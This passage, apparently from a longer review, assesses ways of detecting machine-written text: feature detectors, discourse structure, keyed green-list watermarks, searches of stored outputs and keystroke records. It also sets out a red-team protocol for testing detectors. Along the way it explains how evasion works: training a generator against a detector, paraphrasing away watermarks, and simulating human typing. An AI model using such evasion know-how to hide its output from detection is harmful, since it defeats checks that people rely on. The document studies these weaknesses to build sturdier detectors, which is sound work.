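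But all five features come from two numbers, which a generator could learn to match. The ratio, log ratio and percentage change contain the same information, so a single quantity can supply three of the five votes. Rewording already weakens the signal. The detector missed 18.7% of paraphrased texts and 31.6% of those with substituted synonyms. La Cava and Tagarelli didn't train a generator against the detector, which would be the decisive test.

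The benchmark results may also be optimistic. Binoculars misses nearly all of the benchmark's Mistral news articles sampled with a repetition penalty, so an average miss rate of 1.7% suggests that the new test contained few such texts.

### Discourse structure

A text's discourse structure is the way its parts relate to one another. One sentence may give the cause of an event described in another, or qualify a claim from two paragraphs earlier. A parser can label these relations and join them into a tree, and a detector can count the small patterns that recur. La Cava and Tagarelli cite work by Kim and colleagues (2024) that uses such patterns, called discourse motifs.

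Twenty clauses can form about 1.8 billion differently shaped trees, even if every branch joins exactly two parts and the relations are left unlabeled. A detector that counts recurring patterns uses far less information than the full tree contains, but probably still more than an average surprisal contains.

Structure is also promising because many evasion methods change wording. Dhingra and Pruthi's agent planned each answer itself and then took sentences from a base model, so the plan may still look like a chat assistant's even when the sentences don't. Testing this on their texts would be useful.

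The strongest objection is that people often write to a template. A school may teach every student the same essay plan, and journals prescribe the order of an abstract. A detector that treats regular structure as a sign of AI would penalise writers who follow instructions, and learners of English may rely on templates more than most. Someone trying to evade detection can also copy the outline of a human text, which is much easier than inventing a convincing one. Automatic parsers also make mistakes, particularly on unusual prose, which would affect the counts.

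### Watermarks that depend on a secret key

A watermark is a statistical pattern that the provider adds while the model generates text. *Red Teaming Language Model Detectors with Language Models* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a well-known version by Kirchenbauer and colleagues. Before each token, the software uses the preceding text to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. It then raises the scores of the green tokens, so the text contains more of them than chance would produce. If the division also depends on a secret key, only someone with the key can work out the lists.

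With T tokens, G of them green, and a fraction γ of the vocabulary on each green list, the detector computes

z = (G − γT) / √( T · γ · (1 − γ) )

Suppose half the vocabulary is green and 70% of a text's tokens are green. For 50 tokens, z is 2.8, and unwatermarked text would have at least that many green tokens by chance about once in 300 cases. For 200 tokens, z is 5.7 and the chance is roughly one in 100 million. These odds assume that each token is green or red independently of the others, which may not be true when a text repeats phrases.

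A keyed watermark does well on most of the criteria. The evidence gets stronger as the text gets longer, and a human writer's dialect or fluency is unrelated to the random list of green tokens. Matching perplexity doesn't remove the watermark. An evader can still learn something by checking drafts if the provider offers a public checking tool. The watermark is also weak where the next token is almost certain, because a small bonus for green tokens rarely changes the choice.

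Watermarking's decisive weakness is that someone has to add the watermark. Nicks and colleagues point out that the approach assumes every strong model has one, and that a single strong model with freely available weights breaks this assumption. Such a model can also paraphrase watermarked text. A missing watermark is therefore no evidence that a person wrote the text. Combining signals could help, and *Improving Detection of Watermarked Language Models* (2025) tests watermark scores alongside detectors such as Binoculars and RADAR.

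### Searching a provider's stored outputs

A provider can also store everything its model writes and search it for a close match to a suspicious text. If the search compares meaning, an evader has to change what the text says and not just its wording, which may defeat the purpose of generating it.

Krishna and colleagues (2023), who built the paraphrasing model DIPPER, tested this with a database of 15 million generated texts. The search found 80% to 97% of the paraphrased outputs while wrongly flagging 1% of human texts.

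The method becomes harder as the collection grows. If a human text has a 1% chance of matching something among 15 million stored texts, the same matching threshold with 15 billion would give an average of about ten false matches for every human text. The provider would have to require closer matches and would then miss more paraphrases. School assignments make this worse, because the database might already hold hundreds of answers to the same question, and a student's own answer will resemble some of them.

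Like a watermark, the search covers only models whose providers take part. Those providers must also keep users' text, which may include medical questions or confidential drafts, and let someone else search it.

### Records of the writing process

All these methods examine the finished text or a copy of it. A word processor can instead record how the text was written, including drafts, deletions, pauses and pasted passages. Even a generator that perfectly matched human writing would leave no such record.

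A 1,000-word essay that appears in one paste needs an explanation. So does one typed in 25 minutes without a correction, since that is how long copying it at 40 words a minute would take. A teacher can learn more from the record of the writing process by asking the writer about it, for instance why they moved a paragraph or dropped an argument.

However, a keystroke record doesn't show where the ideas came from. A student can read a chatbot's essay on a phone and retype it with pauses and changes, and software could simulate this. If schools relied on simple measures such as the number of corrections, these would become targets just as perplexity did. People who dictate, draft on paper or use assistive technology would produce unusual records for innocent reasons. Constant recording is also intrusive, so a fair policy would let students offer their drafts as evidence without treating a missing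 record as proof of cheating.

### How to test a detector

To find out how hard a detector is to beat, a developer should test it against ordinary decoding settings, base models, and both a generator and a rewriter trained against the detector's score. Training these two at several strengths, and measuring the quality and factual accuracy of their output at each, would show how much of either an evader has to give up. Hardt and colleagues assume Jury knows this, but a single AUROC doesn't show it.

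The developer should report the share of machine texts caught at a fixed, low false positive rate, and the AUROC, stating whether higher or lower scores indicate machine text. The developer should also try a two-sided threshold before concluding that a generator has matched human text.

Next, the developer can look for differences that the optimisation ignored by fitting a new classifier for each trained generator, using features that were not part of the reward, such as discourse patterns or style. An old classifier may rely on differences that training has removed, as in the experiment by Pedrotti and colleagues. Humanizing may also leave a usable signal. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, the share of distinct words fell from 0.70 to 0.61 after humanizing, though part of that drop must come from the texts being longer. Comparing the humanized texts with human abstracts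 of the same length would show whether the rest of the drop is useful for detection.

Any new feature should then face the same attack. If a short round of further training removes it, the developer has found another perplexity.

Human texts need equally careful testing, with sources that played no part in training the detector or choosing its cut-off. Switching to another collection of news articles exposed the overfitting in the classifier that Dubois and colleagues had trained on many settings. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 200 human texts from RAID, but RAID has been public since 2024, so the companies could have used it in development. Even if the texts were new to the detectors, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as 1.5% at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a university that checks 10,000 human-written essays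 could make 150 false accusations.

Showing that the false-flag rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 human texts with no false flags. The developer needs that many texts from each group they want to make this claim about, including language learners and people who write in rigid formats. If the detector pools a person's documents, each person counts as one test case, so the test would need several documents from each of about 3,000 people.
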